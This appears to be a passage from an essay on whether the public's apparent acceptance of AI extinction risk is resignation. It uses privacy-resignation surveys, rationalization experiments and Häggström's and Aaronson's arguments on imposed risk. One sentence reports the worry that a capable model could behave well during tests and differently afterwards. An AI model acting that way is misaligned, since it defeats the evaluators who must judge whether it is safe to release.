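Researchers have done this for a related subject, the personal data that companies collect online. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow explain why people hand over their data even though they want to control what companies know about them. These people feel unable to control it, a condition Draper and Turow call "digital resignation", and they argue that giving up is a rational response. Companies often argue instead that people who hand over their data can't mind very much, whatever they say in surveys.

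To measure it, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, surveyed 2,014 American adults in the late summer of 2022. They mixed two statements in among ten others so that nobody would notice the connection. One was that the person wanted control over what marketers could learn about her online, and 91% agreed. The other was that she had come to believe she had little such control, and 79% agreed. They counted people as resigned if they agreed with both, which 74% did. Only 18% said that they didn't care what companies learned about them, so there were far more Rosas than Ivans. (In 2015, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans resigned to giving up personal data, study finds*, the figure was already more than half.)

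Turow and colleagues then asked whether people would give a supermarket personal information in return for discounts, and 47% said yes. Of those who said yes, 81% were resigned. Turow and colleagues take this as a sign that people hand over data because they have given up. That is partly convincing, but most people in the survey were resigned whatever they said about the supermarket. If \(x\) is the percentage of resigned people among the 53% who didn't say yes, then

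$$0.47 \times 81 + 0.53 \times x = 74,$$

which makes \(x\) about 68. So resignation was more common among the people who took the deal, but only by 13 points. About half of those who took it also thought that such exchanges were fair, which means that many must have been resigned and content with the bargain at the same time.

The survey does show that going along with something is poor evidence of accepting it. People who use a chatbot at work because everyone else does may be in the same position as the shoppers. They may even have less choice, since a shopper can refuse the discount, but giving up the chatbot would not protect anyone from an engineered pandemic.

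Draper and Turow also argue that companies' routine practices encourage people to feel helpless. In the Policy & Internet interview *We aren't "rational actors" when it comes to privacy*, Draper says this can discourage people from acting together, whether or not the companies intend it. Something similar could happen with AI. Häggström quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". Someone who believes that has no reason to write to her senator. But Altman helps decide what happens, so we should treat his remark like the waterworks chief's announcement that the store will never close.

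The people whom Turow and colleagues counted as resigned hadn't given up on government action. In the same survey, 79% said it was urgent for Congress to regulate how companies use personal information. The large majority for AI rules in Gallup's survey looks similar. Many people seem to think that they can do nothing by themselves but that a government could do something, so their inaction doesn't mean that they tolerate the risk.

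### What certainty does to opinions

Even if most people say in a few years that they accept AI risk, that might be because they feel powerless. People tend to think better of things they believe they are stuck with.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) ran the best-known test of this in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, where they tried to reconcile two findings. In some experiments, people who lost a freedom persuaded themselves that they hadn't wanted it much (rationalization), while in others they became angry and wanted it more (reactance). Laurin and colleagues suspected that the response depended on whether the loss was certain.

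They told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students who thought the change was certain liked it more than the first group did. Those who thought it could still fail liked it less, though this difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Only students who drove often showed these effects, presumably because those who seldom drove had nothing to lose.

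The students may have assumed that a law was better because it was certain to pass. A second experiment tested this on 258 Americans, half of whom read about a ban on using a phone while driving in the United States and half about the same ban in India. If people had only been inferring that a ban must be sensible if it was certain to pass, the Indian ban should have affected them too, but it didn't. People who read that the American ban was certain said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them, while those who read that officials might reject it said it mattered more, even if the chance of rejection was quite small.

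These are small experiments. The second divided its 258 people among eight groups, or about 32 in each. There seems to be no published direct replication, and the related studies give a mixed picture:

- Laurin later ran three field studies, which the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes. San Franciscans thought better of a ban on selling plastic water bottles just after it began than just before. Smokers in Ontario, once a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios had started, remembered having smoked less in those places. Americans thought better of Trump's presidency once he had taken office, including those who had wanted somebody else.
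- Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, in seven studies that Becker (2025) summarises, also found much more resistance before a rule took effect than afterwards. They explain it differently. Before a change people notice what they will lose, and afterwards they pay more attention to what society gains.
- Uhl-Haedicke, Klackl and colleagues (2019), in *Turning Restriction Into Change*, told 109 students in Salzburg about a green initiative at their university. Some heard that taking part would be voluntary, some that it would be compulsory, and some that it would be compulsory for a six-month trial. Neither kind of compulsion produced significantly more reactance.

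Other researchers have found that people object less to a change once it is in place, but it is less certain that these people are deceiving themselves. If Granulo and colleagues are right, some people object less because they have seen the benefits, which could be a good reason.

Findings about speed limits also may not carry over to the risk of extinction. Laurin and colleagues warn that some restrictions may be too sudden or too horrible for people to rationalize, such as a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages. A risk also differs from a restriction because people can forget about it between news stories. Still, if people do get used to AI risk in this way, resignation would weaken their objection until they sounded like Ivan, and a survey that asked only "Do you accept the risk?" would count them as accepting it.

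Pollsters could check this with the same design as the experiments, by truthfully telling half of their sample that the EU can already restrict dangerous models and that Congress could pass a law to do the same, and then asking everyone how acceptable the risk is. If people were tolerating the risk on principle, learning that somebody could stop it shouldn't change their answers much, but if they had only resigned themselves to it, more of them should object. The new answers wouldn't be fully reliable either, because the experiments suggest that people exaggerate how much something matters to them while they still have a chance of getting their way.

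### May anyone accept this risk for everyone?

Even a government that met every condition for toleration would be letting other people run the risk. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argues that AI companies have no right to impose that risk, and his argument would also count against a government that let them. He imagines you and your family in a taxi, waiting at a bridge that is opening for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would naturally refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Altman deciding whether to release a new model, and thinks Altman has even more reason to be careful, because nobody knows the probability of disaster, everyone on Earth is at risk, and Altman, unlike the driver, has not asked the people he would endanger.

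Häggström doesn't demand zero risk. He wouldn't object to a chance of one in \(10^{30}\), which is far smaller than the risk of crossing a street. But even one chance in a million of killing all eight billion people comes to

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 8{,}000 \text{ expected deaths.}$$

He doesn't treat this sum as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. His case depends more on his judgement that the present risk is well above 10%. He puts the burden of proof on the developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He thinks they can't, partly because a clever enough model could behave well during the tests and differently afterwards. He concludes that their conduct is morally impermissible.

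Some people inside the companies give similar figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to Axios. That is roughly 1% a year, a hundred times the highest risk that HSE would let an industrial plant impose on any member of the public. His estimate is a personal judgement that nobody can check, but it would have to be a hundred times too high for the risk to fall within HSE's limit.

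Every option we have carries some risk of extinction, so it can't be right to go further than Häggström and say that nobody may ever accept such a risk on behalf of everyone else. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, points out that other things could destroy us if we don't build advanced AI, and that AI might save us from them. He would therefore carry on with AI as long as the chance of extinction was below 2%, a threshold he calls his "Faust parameter". A government that banned AI would also be choosing a risk for everyone without being able to get everyone's consent. Häggström concedes that giving each person a veto would stop nearly every large project. He asks instead for democratic consent, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. He saw nothing of the kind when he wrote in August 2025.

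Aaronson's reply defeats the absolute rule, but it supports less risk than it seems to. His 2% has to cover AI development as a whole. If each new model carried its own 2% chance of ending the world, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be

$$0.98^{35} \approx 0.49.$$

The reply also compares building AI now with never building it, but governments could choose to build it later. Suppose (the figures are invented) that other dangers have a 3% chance of destroying humanity over the next hundred years, spread evenly, and that advanced AI would halve it. AI would then reduce the risk from those dangers by 1.5 percentage points over the century, and waiting ten years would give up about a tenth of that, or 0.15 points. If ten years of safety research could reduce the danger from AI itself by 0.2 points, from 2% to 1.8%, humanity would be more likely to survive if everyone waited.

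Waiting would have other drawbacks, since people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. It would also work only if every country with a serious AI industry waited. Neither the European Union nor the United States can arrange that alone, but each can propose it to the others.
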